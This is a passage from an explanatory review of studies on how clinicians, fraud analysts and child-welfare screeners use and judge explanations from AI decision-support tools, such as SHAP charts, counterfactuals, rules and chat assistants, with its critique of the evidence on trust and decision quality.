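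Eighteen of the 23 participants found the bar chart easy to interpret. Fifteen also found it convincing when deciding whether to accept a recommendation. However, those fifteen had been almost as satisfied with the score alone (an average of 5.4) as they were with the explanation (5.6), so they seem to have liked the tool with or without the explanation.

Before the test, 20 of the 23 participants had said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation. The more a participant wanted this, the less the bare score helped them make safe decisions (r = −0.653, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one) and handle uncertain cases (r = −0.553). So the bare score left some clinicians wanting more, but this doesn't show that the bar chart gave them what they wanted. Slightly more participants, 22, wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was. CORONET doesn't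 report this, though the distance between a patient's score and the threshold of 1.0 gives a rough idea.

### Confirmation bias and added effort

Wysocki and colleagues also suspect that the explanations increased confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They base this on how long participants took per patient, and the table gives the median times.

| | Decision agreed with the tool | Decision went against the tool |
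|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score with explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Participants who agreed with the tool decided significantly faster when they saw the explanation than when they saw only the score. The researchers interpreted this to mean that these participants saw features that fitted their own opinion, felt reassured and stopped thinking.

The fast agreement may have more ordinary causes than confirmation bias. Participants always saw the patients with explanations second, when they had some practice and may have been getting bored. Nine participants spent less than six minutes on all ten patients together. Someone in a hurry is likely to accept the recommendation, so agreement would look fast whatever was on the screen. To measure confirmation bias directly, researchers would need to record each clinician's opinion before showing the advice.

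The evidence that explanations took more effort is also weak. Participants took longer to go against an explained recommendation than an unexplained one (84 versus 61 seconds), but neither this difference nor the difference in total time was significant. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that mental effort may have lowered some participants' ratings, but they didn't measure effort. They also count the extra time as a possible benefit, because a clinician who reflects before overruling the tool may be less likely to follow it blindly. Both interpretations are possible, and the times alone don't show which is right.

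The study deliberately included one patient in each set for whom the tool's recommendation was wrong. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it recommended discharging these two patients, who needed admission because of their cancer treatment. One of them, Daniel, had developed kidney problems and a dangerous breakdown of tumour cells after chemotherapy. The other, Christine, had also recently had chemotherapy. Of the 23 participants, 15 agreed to send Daniel home when they saw only the score, and 11 agreed to send Christine home when they also saw the explanation.

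This is one of the more encouraging results for the explanation. A clinician who sees that every bar concerns COVID-19 might realise that the tool has overlooked the chemotherapy. But the danger may have been easier to spot in Christine's case than in Daniel's, although the researchers considered the two similarly difficult. They could have checked this by showing half the participants Daniel's case with the explanation and Christine's without it.

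### Survival estimates in Vienna

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, recorded physicians' opinions before showing them an AI system's advice. They asked 32 anaesthetists and intensive-care physicians to imagine that the pandemic had left too few intensive-care beds. Each physician read the paper records of 59 real, critically ill patients and estimated each patient's chance of surviving if admitted to intensive care. The physician then saw the AI system's estimate, gave a second one, and chose between intensive care and palliative care. Each physician had four hours for the whole task.

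The physicians believed they were getting advice from two AI systems, one with explanations and one without. Both systems actually showed the same preset probability for a given patient, and the researchers randomly chose which system each physician saw for that patient. The explanation was a chart of influential factors that resembled a SHAP plot, but some of the factors were fictional and all the values were random.

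| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Median weight of advice | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Median trust recalled after the study, out of 10 | 4 | 7 |

The physicians moved about a third of the way towards the advice in both conditions, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.115). The researchers had expected the explanation to increase the advice's influence and planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2, but the observed difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction.

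In 30% of cases, the physicians didn't move toward the AI's advice at all. In the rest, the median weight of advice was 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the AI's advice. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that they moved a third of the way.

Overall, the second estimate was a median of 4 percentage points closer to the advice than the first. Even a shift this small could matter for a borderline patient. Physicians were about equally likely to choose intensive care or palliative care when they estimated a 51% chance of survival, and each additional point multiplied the odds of intensive care by 1.16. An increase of four points would therefore raise the probability of intensive care from 50% to about 64%, if a shift caused by the advice has the same effect as any other difference between estimates.

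Laxar and colleagues don't compare the estimates with what happened to the patients, so we can't tell whether the advice made the estimates more accurate. The explanation's chart was random, so it could hardly have helped physicians decide when to follow the advice. Some physicians rightly questioned the factors it showed. The researchers suggest that these doubts and the time pressure may be why the explanation didn't increase the advice's influence. A sound explanation might have done better.

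The trust ratings are harder to interpret. At the end of the session, physicians gave the software as a whole a median of 4 out of 10. The separate ratings in the table come from February 2023, at least seven months after the last session, and only from physicians who could remember. The explained system received a 7, although its explanations were random numbers, and the difference between the two ratings was significant (p = 0.007). The physicians may really have trusted the explained system more while following it no more closely, or they may have forgotten the details and answered from a general belief that a system that gives reasons deserves more trust.

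However, physicians who reported more trust in the software at the end of the session had followed it more (r = 0.56), and those who thought it had influenced them were usually right (r = 0.81). In the sepsis experiments, doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict what they did. The two results are compatible, because a doctor's opinion of a system may affect her decisions even if her opinion of its explanations doesn't.

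The label on the advice also seems to have mattered. In the written questionnaires, physicians rated the influence of calculated medical scores at 3.8 out of 10 and that of the AI at 5.7. They didn't know that the "AI" was based on the 4C score, a conventional formula for predicting death from COVID-19. Clinicians in the strep experiment had shown the opposite preference, trusting the familiar Centor score slightly more than the AI. Some of the Vienna physicians also wrote that triage depends partly on experience that can't be put into numbers, so a list of features would leave it out.

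### A feature list, a decision tree and a Bayesian network

In their study of COVID-19 admissions, described earlier, Bergomi and colleagues asked ten clinicians to compare three explanations. Five of the clinicians specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine.

Two of the explanations, a SHAP chart and one from AraucanaXAI, described the same black-box model. AraucanaXAI generates artificial patients similar to the real one, fits a small decision tree to the black box's predictions for them, and shows the real patient's path through the tree as a series of if-then rules. The third explanation came from a Bayesian network, a separate model that represents how features and outcomes depend on one another and that researchers consider readable without added explanation.

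For each patient, the clinicians rated from 1 to 6 how intuitively understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them make a proper decision. SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. The clinicians preferred SHAP for 58% of patients. Infectious-disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, while emergency physicians chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency physician, who thought aloud during the survey, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

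The Bayesian network's low ratings are a problem for Rudin's argument that doctors should use readable models instead of explained black boxes, because a model that its developers can read can still confuse doctors. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that their training video may not have explained the network well enough, so more teaching might have helped. The additive pneumonia model's curves are also much easier to read than a network of probabilities.

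The ratings are opinions about understanding, since the clinicians never had to predict what the model would do. Clinicians usually found explanations more helpful when they found them easier to understand, with correlations above 0.45 overall. But two clinicians who looked at the same patient often disagreed, and none of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement about any of the three explanations. The average rating from ten people may therefore be a poor guide to how another clinician will react.

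SHAP's simplicity could also be a drawback. The two clinicians who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. Bergomi and colleagues suspect the easy chart encourages over-reliance, while the tree makes people think. They couldn't test this because the clinicians saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed with a prediction.

On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of all the model's predictions, right and wrong. A later review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, wrongly presents this figure as their agreement with the wrong predictions. The three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed less often, between 70% and 80% of the time, while both of those who were sceptical of AI agreed 90% of the time. With so few people, these differences may well be due to chance.

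### What the reviews of clinicians' trust found

Most studies of explanations and trust are small, so it helps to review many of them together. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies published by March 2023. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes only studies with at least 30 participants, from a search up to May 2025. The imaging review covers studies of medical images up to November 2025.

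| Review | Studies of trust | Rise | Mixed | No change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 10 | 4 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Medical imaging review | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The three reviews define trust differently, and some studies may appear in more than one review, so the rows shouldn't be added up. One of the three studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues count as showing no change was inconclusive.

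Explanations raised trust in 73% of the imaging studies but in only 40% of the larger studies that Jackson and colleagues collected. Study quality may explain part of the difference. About two-thirds of the studies in the imaging review had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias. Twenty of the imaging studies had no formal comparison condition. Clinicians who see only explained predictions and report that the explanations increased their trust are giving the same kind of opinion as the 79% in the acute-care survey.

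The review by Rosenbacke and colleagues has a similar problem. They conclude that a majority of the studies found a rise in trust, but only five of the ten did. In one of the five, 295 Taiwanese physicians said whether explanations increased their trust. In another, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had done so. A third study didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

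Only three of the ten studies used tables of patient data, the kind of data behind most feature lists. Trust rose in one, and the results on trust were mixed in the other two, which came from the same team and concerned cancer treatment. In that team's interviews, some doctors and pharmacists skipped the explanations because they were too long or seemed redundant. Others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought, which somewhat supports the suspicion of confirmation bias in the Manchester study. In the team's later experiment, participants accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them recognise wrong recommendations.

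A fall in trust can be desirable. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations lowered trust when the AI's advice was wrong, as good explanations should. The reviewers recommend that researchers aim for appropriate trust, where clinicians trust the AI only when that trust is warranted. The effects on performance were also mixed. Of 13 studies, five found that explanations improved clinicians' performance, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse.

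*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies from medicine and other fields and found a significant but moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability. This seems consistent with the medical reviews. Explanations probably raise trust on average, but not reliably enough for a hospital to assume that a particular explanation will. The content also matters. In the experiment on blood products in the next section, clinicians were more satisfied when a SHAP chart came with a written clinical explanation.

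*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reported one of the clearest increases in trust. Clinicians judged images first with an AI's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well, and their trust in the diagnoses rose by an average of 17.5%. Their trust averaged 7.55 when the AI agreed with them and 4.8 when it didn't. The display also showed the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, but average trust was nearly the same when confidence was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96).

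## Blood products before surgery: a feature list against a clinical explanation

Before an operation, a doctor may have to decide which blood products to order in case the patient needs them. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians with experience of this decision saw advice from software in three versions. On average, they followed the advice more closely when it came with a SHAP chart than when it came alone, and most closely when it came with both the chart and a written clinical explanation. Feature lists had made little difference to doses in the sepsis experiments or to survival estimates in Vienna, so this is the best evidence so far that an explanation can influence doctors' decisions. The researchers measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether the decisions improved.

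### Acceptance by seniority and department

Each clinician judged six vignettes with each version of the advice, and the researchers varied the order of the versions. Clinicians answered before and after seeing the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they moved from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. The average rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7. The table breaks this down by seniority and by department, so most clinicians appear in two rows.

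| Group | Result alone | Result with SHAP | Result with SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Faculty, the most senior group, gave the least weight to the bare result, but with the full explanation they followed the advice as closely as residents did. The published averages imply only 11 faculty, along with 9 fellows and 43 residents. The significance tests for these groups compare all three versions at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the SHAP chart.

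Among clinicians in surgical departments, the differences in weight of advice were not significant (p = 0.670). But their trust scores rose from 25.1 to 29.0 and then 30.9, and their satisfaction and usability ratings also rose significantly. A survey of trust alone would have suggested that the explanations worked as well on them as on the other clinicians. This group had only about 20 clinicians, so the study could have missed a modest effect on their decisions.

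*Assessing Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, a study of blood-ordering software for chest surgery, suggests a possible reason. One participant wrote on a sticky note that someone who relies on experience and doesn't know a new tool may keep using the existing method.

Usability, scored out of 100, averaged 60.3 for the result alone, 68.5 with the chart and 72.7 with both the chart and the clinical explanation. Clinicians rated their agreement that the software was unnecessarily complex at just under 2 out of 5 for all three versions, so the additions didn't make it seem more complicated.

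Residents' satisfaction scores were 19.4, 26.6 and 31.6. The first increase is hard to interpret because the questionnaire measures satisfaction with an explanation, and clinicians who saw the result alone had no explanation to rate. The increase from 26.6 to 31.6 is more informative because both scores are ratings of an explanation.

### Whether following the advice was a good idea

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood and the software recommends 6. With a weight of advice of 0.5, she revises her order to 4 units. If a better explanation raises the weight to 0.7, she revises it to 4.8. If the patient needs 6 units, the better explanation reduces her shortfall from 2 units to 1.2. If 2 units would have been enough, the same increase in the weight of advice raises her excess from 2 units to 2.8.

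A hospital would therefore need separate results for right and wrong advice. The researchers' conclusion that a clinical explanation increases acceptance is well supported, but greater acceptance would be a concern if the software were often wrong. In the experiment described earlier in which a language model advised physicians, supporting citations seemed to increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

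The results may differ from those in Vienna because Laxar and colleagues used charts with random values, and an explanation that makes clinical sense is probably more persuasive.

### More information or a better format?

An invented example shows how the second and third versions of such advice might differ. A SHAP chart could have long bars for "haemoglobin 9 g/dl" and "liver resection", both raising the predicted need for blood. A clinical explanation might read: "This patient is already anaemic and is having an operation that can cause heavy bleeding, so he has little reserve." The chart includes the anaemia and the operation, but the doctor would have to supply the medical reasoning about reserve herself.

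The blood-product experiment does not isolate the effect of format, because the third version kept the SHAP chart and added information to it. Clinicians may have responded to the medical reasoning, to the use of sentences, or just to seeing more support for the advice. A fourth version, with sentences that only restated the chart, would have helped to separate these possibilities. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) therefore gives the format too much credit when it describes the experiment as showing that clinician-friendly formats did better than raw SHAP charts.

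A survey of 14 health workers in Bangladesh has the same problem. In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) report that participants preferred SHAP combined with clinical rules in 30 of 42 responses, but the combined version also included more clinical information. For the high-risk patient, the preference over SHAP alone was only eight to six.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the effects of content and format, using members of the public to represent patients and medical students to represent practitioners. It compared SHAP with occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records how much the prediction changes. Participants trusted the occlusion explanations more and felt they understood them better. But once the researchers accounted for format, occlusion kept its advantage only when it was presented as text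 and SHAP as a chart. They concluded that format often matters more than content.

Changing what the bars represent can also make a large difference. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates psychosis risk from interview transcripts, then asked 28 clinical experts to rate how interpretable several explanations were.

| Explanation | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
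| SHAP bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| SHAP bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Written narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart with narrative | 4.32 |

Replacing words with symptoms raised the rating by 1.53, and adding a narrative to the symptom chart raised it by only another 0.61. Psychiatrists already use categories such as "ideas of guilt", whereas single words from a long interview mean little to them. If clinicians dislike a SHAP chart, its developers could therefore start by grouping the features into clinical concepts, and the grouping is much easier to check than generated prose. Fong and colleagues developed the new formats with clinicians, and the study measured only opinions, so it doesn't show that either change would improve a diagnosis.

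### What clinicians ask for beyond a list

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for a cardiac arrest they hadn't expected, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a high-risk score for a patient who seemed generally well.

The clinicians did want to know which features led to a prediction, especially when it conflicted with their own judgement. But the clinician quoted near the start, who wanted to know the equation and its weights, added that these were "just not that helpful" if they gave too much detail.

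They also wanted information that a feature list usually leaves out. Some suggested that the software report a result only when the prediction was very certain, because staff already had too many alarms. Intensive-care clinicians wanted to know which change in the patient's condition had led to the prediction. A list with high lactate at the top doesn't show whether the lactate has been high all day or has doubled in the last hour.

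Tonekaboni and colleagues also argue that an explanation should help clinicians decide what to do next, such as whether to check on the patient or order a test. By this standard, a bar for age is of little use if the doctor would do the same for a patient of any age, even if the model relies heavily on age. Many accurate lists would fail this test, which is stricter than faithfulness or plausibility. Most of the clinicians in their study already knew something about machine learning in medicine, so clinicians without that knowledge might have asked for something simpler.

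Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heard similar requests in Germany from 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist. After examining a prediction that a patient's heart failure would soon get worse, the participants suggested adding normal ranges and showing how laboratory values had changed. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately or adjust treatment.

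Despite these gaps, 12 of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first among three explanations. Several liked it because they could read it quickly. A cardiologist with 40 years of experience said that a bar chart showed what mattered much faster than scanning numbers did, and that "in everyday practice, visualization beats text". This is a reason for caution about studies that favour written explanations, since a paragraph that a doctor likes in an experiment may be too slow to read in a busy clinic.

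Ten of the 15 also said that the SHAP explanation agreed with their own clinical view, which was probably part of its appeal. Seven were confused at some point about what the chart's values meant, but a short explanation from the interviewer usually resolved this. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS* similarly concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation.

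The interviews also show how doctors might overinterpret the chart. One cardiologist said they would consider the chart when choosing doses and would investigate problems such as anaemia. Investigating anaemia in a patient with heart failure is reasonable, but a long bar for haemoglobin doesn't show that treating the anaemia would lower the patient's risk.

Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) encountered the same difficulty in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*. They showed four physicians and four intensive-care nurses a mock-up of software that would recommend ventilator settings, with a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the recommendation. Everyone could read the chart, but one physician commented, "Importance is not clear. Which consequences should be drawn?" A physician who sees that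 a measurement has an importance of 80% still doesn't know whether to change a setting, repeat the measurement or do nothing.

Most of the physicians still thought the chart suitable for clinical work, while the nurses doubted that they would use it. Both groups liked a simpler first screen, which showed how certain the prediction was and warned of unusual input values. Only the physicians had helped develop the software, so the difference in opinion may reflect familiarity with the project as much as profession.

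Giving clinicians more of what they ask for doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that combined a feature list with a graph of the patient's risk over successive visits, comparisons with other patients and a generated recommendation. The 16 clinicians, from nephrology and obstetrics, reported less mental workload and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy was about the same as in the comparison condition. They also wanted more specific help, such as suggestions for follow-up tests. The study may have been too small to detect an improvement in accuracy, but if there was none, the added confidence isn't clearly a benefit.

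### Counterfactuals, rules and similar patients

A counterfactual explanation shows how a patient's values would have to differ for the model's prediction to change. The physician who asked about consequences seems to have wanted this. Haas and colleagues included a table of three counterfactuals for their heart-failure patient, and participants ranked it second on average.

Six participants at first misread the three rows as the patient's results over time. Seven found the table too dense or slow to read. One cardiologist objected that a sodium level of 155 would be incompatible with life, and worried that a row with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give a transfusion, which "wouldn't be the right step". The row means only that the model predicts a lower risk for a patient with higher haemoglobin.

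Developers can restrict counterfactuals to realistic values and to things a doctor could change. That would rule out the impossible sodium level, but it wouldn't solve the transfusion problem, because doctors can change haemoglobin. Doctors would still need evidence from outside the model about the effects of treatment.

Rules have the opposite weakness. The third explanation in the German interviews was a rule based on two laboratory values, produced by a method called Anchors. Any patient who met both conditions had a predicted risk of 67% to 100%. Ten participants thought the rule was too simple or learned nothing new from it, although a few liked how quickly they could read it.

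All four physicians in the ventilation study rejected simplified rules as unsuitable for clinical work. Three of them had rated the rules easy to understand and visually appealing, so clarity ratings alone would have favored the rules. The physicians feared that the rules would give users a false sense of understanding the software, and that inexperienced staff might learn relationships that nobody had clinically validated.

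Whether similar patients make a good explanation seems to depend on the task. The clinicians in Toronto thought examples could help with a diagnosis but didn't want to study them during an emergency. This fits Gomez and colleagues' strep experiment, in which clinicians agreed with correct advice more often when they saw similar cases than when they saw a bar chart. A telehealth provider comparing photographs of throats has more time than an intensive-care doctor responding to an alarm.

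### Asking questions instead of reading a chart

Doctors want different information at different times, so software could let them ask for it. TalkToModel, a 2023 system, translated users' questions into commands that queried a model. According to Barbu and colleagues, it interpreted at most 76.8% of requests correctly. They also report that earlier studies generally found people without machine learning expertise preferred conversation to a dashboard of charts and controls.

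Barbu and colleagues directly compared their chat assistant and dashboard. Both used the same heart-disease model and offered the same SHAP values, counterfactuals and tools for changing a patient's data. This is a cleaner comparison than the blood-product experiment because the explanations didn't change with the format. However, they excluded half of their ten participants, partly because some answers showed signs of improper AI assistance. The remaining five were students and practitioners from several health fields.

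The clearest difference appeared when participants were asked to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five did so correctly with the chat assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the top feature for the model as a whole, which the dashboard displayed next to the patient's own chart. Two of them noted that they weren't sure which ranking the question meant. The chat and dashboard questions concerned different patients, but the mistake is easy to understand, and a developer could probably prevent much of it by labelling or separating the charts.

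Participants also found the chat assistant easier to use and its explanations clearer, by a median of two points out of five. They didn't trust it more, and they were no more likely to want to use it in future. All three participants interviewed wanted a tool that combined the chat with the dashboard. One thought a dashboard looked more professional in a clinic.

When asked what kind of model had made the predictions, one of the five participants named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The classifier was a small decision tree. A dashboard could hardly have caused this mistake. Someone who confuses the two models may judge the reliability of a heart-disease prediction by how well the chat assistant writes.

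### When generated text departs from the weights

A language model can turn a SHAP chart into fluent prose, but the prose may include claims that aren't in the chart. Given the pneumonia model's negative weight for asthma, for example, it could write that patients with asthma are at lower risk because they recognise breathing problems early and seek help. That might be partly true, but the weight doesn't give a reason. A doctor would have noticed something odd in the bare list, whereas the paragraph makes it sound sensible. A human writer who tried to make every explanation clinically convincing could do the same harm.

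The psychosis system shows how such departures could arise. One language model first summarises each part of the interview in the third person. The classifier takes the summary as input, and SHAP identifies the sentence that contributed most to a high-risk prediction. A second language model then writes a narrative based on that sentence, the sentences around it and a quotation from the interview.

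Fong and colleagues give this example of a highlighted sentence: "They admit to constantly dwelling on past problems, which significantly impact their daily life." The accompanying narrative, apparently about the same person, quotes the interviewee as saying that the problem "affects little things in life". Other parts of the interview may justify the stronger wording. But if the first language model exaggerated, the SHAP values would faithfully explain a prediction based on the exaggeration, and a clinician would have to check the transcript to discover the error.

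The neighbouring sentences make the narrative easier to follow, but they may have contributed nothing to the prediction or even counted against it. A bar chart would show this in the length and direction of its bars. In a paragraph, these sentences can look as important as the one that mattered.

Barbu and colleagues prevent the language model from altering the results by never passing them to it. When a user asks a question, the language model chooses which calculation to run and describes it. Separate software then runs the calculation and displays the numbers in a fixed template. The answers read less naturally than a generated paragraph, but the language model can't invent a SHAP value or change its sign.

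The language model can still choose the wrong calculation. The one used in the study responded correctly to 87% of 343 test requests, some of them deliberately ambiguous or impossible to fulfil. When the user didn't specify a patient, some of the other models tested sometimes chose patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it. The doctor would then see an accurate explanation of another patient's prediction, so the template should always identify the patient.

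## Fraud analysts and other specialists doing their own work

Most of the clinicians in the experiments so far judged written cases, often with advice that researchers had scripted. Fraud analysts, child-welfare screeners and sleep technicians have tried explanations from actual models, in conditions closer to their usual work. They mostly liked the explanations, as the clinicians did, but there is little evidence that the explanations improved their decisions. The experiment with fraud analysts is the clearest test, because researchers ran it twice with the same three people.

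### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

An online retailer uses a model to score each purchase's fraud risk. The system automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, so the analysts mainly review those in between, where the model is least certain.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts past transactions from this system. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then the details with the model's score, and finally both plus a list of six features. The list came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method for models made of decision trees. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

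| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |

The score alone made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to little better than guessing. Adding a list seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

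The three methods also chose quite different features. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed features for the same transaction. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's lists. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide quickly.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues made the experiment more like the analysts' job. They used the real fraud rate among reviewed transactions, 15%, and let the analysts refer suspicious transactions to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo lists, one of random features and one of irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an IP address. The analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each condition.

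The main measure was money:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions

The researchers estimated the costs from the retailer's data and the analysts' advice. Approving a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400, because the customer will probably come back. Blocking it loses $80 of that $400 on average. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. Lower regret is better.

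| What the analysts saw | Regret | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
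| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, although it didn't significantly reduce regret. Much of the time saved came from fewer referrals, each of which the researchers counted as ten minutes. None of the lists significantly reduced regret or improved accuracy compared with the score alone, and the SHAP and TreeInterpreter lists significantly slowed the analysts down. The random features did about as well as the real explanations.

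LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, though neither differed significantly from the results with the score alone. Accuracy is a poor measure here because an analyst who approved everything would let through all the fraud and still be right about 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table.

The analysts caught a smaller share of the fraud with the lists than with the score alone. The lists may have caused this drop, but each condition included only about 75 fraudulent transactions, and the difference was not significant. The share also fell with the placebo lists. All the conditions with lists came after the others, so the analysts' habits may have changed as the experiment went on.

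### Why the conclusion changed

Neither experiment showed that the lists helped analysts make more correct decisions than the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusions drastically different from those of the first experiment. They say Jesus and colleagues attributed a significant gain in accuracy to the explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain was not significant. The score did have opposite effects, lowering accuracy in the first experiment and raising it in the second.

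The different fraud rates explain some of the change. If only 15% of the transactions in the first experiment had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of the fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate purchases, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78–80% with the lists. Data only would no longer have come first, but the score would still have come last, so the fraud rates can't explain all of the change.

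Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be rare may also have made worse decisions when half the transactions were fraudulent. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's impossible to say how much each one mattered. Chance may have contributed too, since the first experiment had only 200 transactions in each condition without a list.

In the second experiment, the analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases over the score alone were significant for LIME and TreeInterpreter, although neither improved the decisions.

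The analysts were less confident with the random and irrelevant features than with the real explanations, and they rated the available information much lower. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the analysts could recognise unreasonable explanations but couldn't turn this into better decisions. That seems a little harsh, because someone who rightly ignores a useless list still has the score and the data, and should do about as well as with those alone. It is more disappointing that the lists the analysts found credible were no more useful.

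### What child-welfare screeners used and found confusing

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with screeners in a Colorado county who decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. A team usually spends five to ten minutes on a report. The county was introducing a regression model that used 461 features to predict how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years. The model converted the prediction to a score from 1 to 20.

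Before the researchers built any explanations, the screeners tried the score on past cases. They tended to disregard it when it conflicted with their own judgement, and one team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. The screeners were confident they would want to know why the model made its predictions.

In the main test, 13 screeners judged up to seven reports each, with the score and several displays. The table shows how often they called each display helpful.

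| Display | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| SHAP contributions for this child | 91.8% |
| Feature values in past cases with the same score | 20.5% |
| Tool for changing the child's feature values | 16.4% |
| Importance of each feature to the whole model | 0% |

The SHAP list was the default screen, which probably helped it. It also suited screeners because they normally discuss which factors raise or lower the risk to a child. Zytek and colleagues adopted the screeners' terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors", because a "positive contribution" would have meant a higher risk of harm.

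Even so, the list confused people. It initially showed all the features, including hundreds with little or no effect. It had one entry for the child's age and others for age groups, so an age group could have a long bar while age itself had almost none. Entries such as "child has siblings: false" were also hard to read. The researchers shortened the list to ten features by default, combined the age entries by adding their contributions, and reworded entries marked "false", for example as "child does not have siblings".

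A harder problem to fix arose when a screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents lowered the predicted risk and couldn't imagine why that would be protective. The pneumonia model had similarly predicted lower risk when a blood test was missing, and neither model was a black box. Zytek and colleagues argue that understandable features may matter more to users than a simple model.

The screeners also objected to seeing similar past cases, the display that had worked best in the strep experiment. Their profession discourages basing decisions on similar cases, because this can introduce bias or become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The researchers left that display out of the test.

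The study can't show whether the SHAP list improved screening. The reports were real, with the names changed, but the feature values were synthetic, so there was no true outcome to compare with the screeners' decisions.

### Sleep scoring with and without explanations

Sleep technicians look through overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals with at least four years' experience to score real recordings with help from a neural network.

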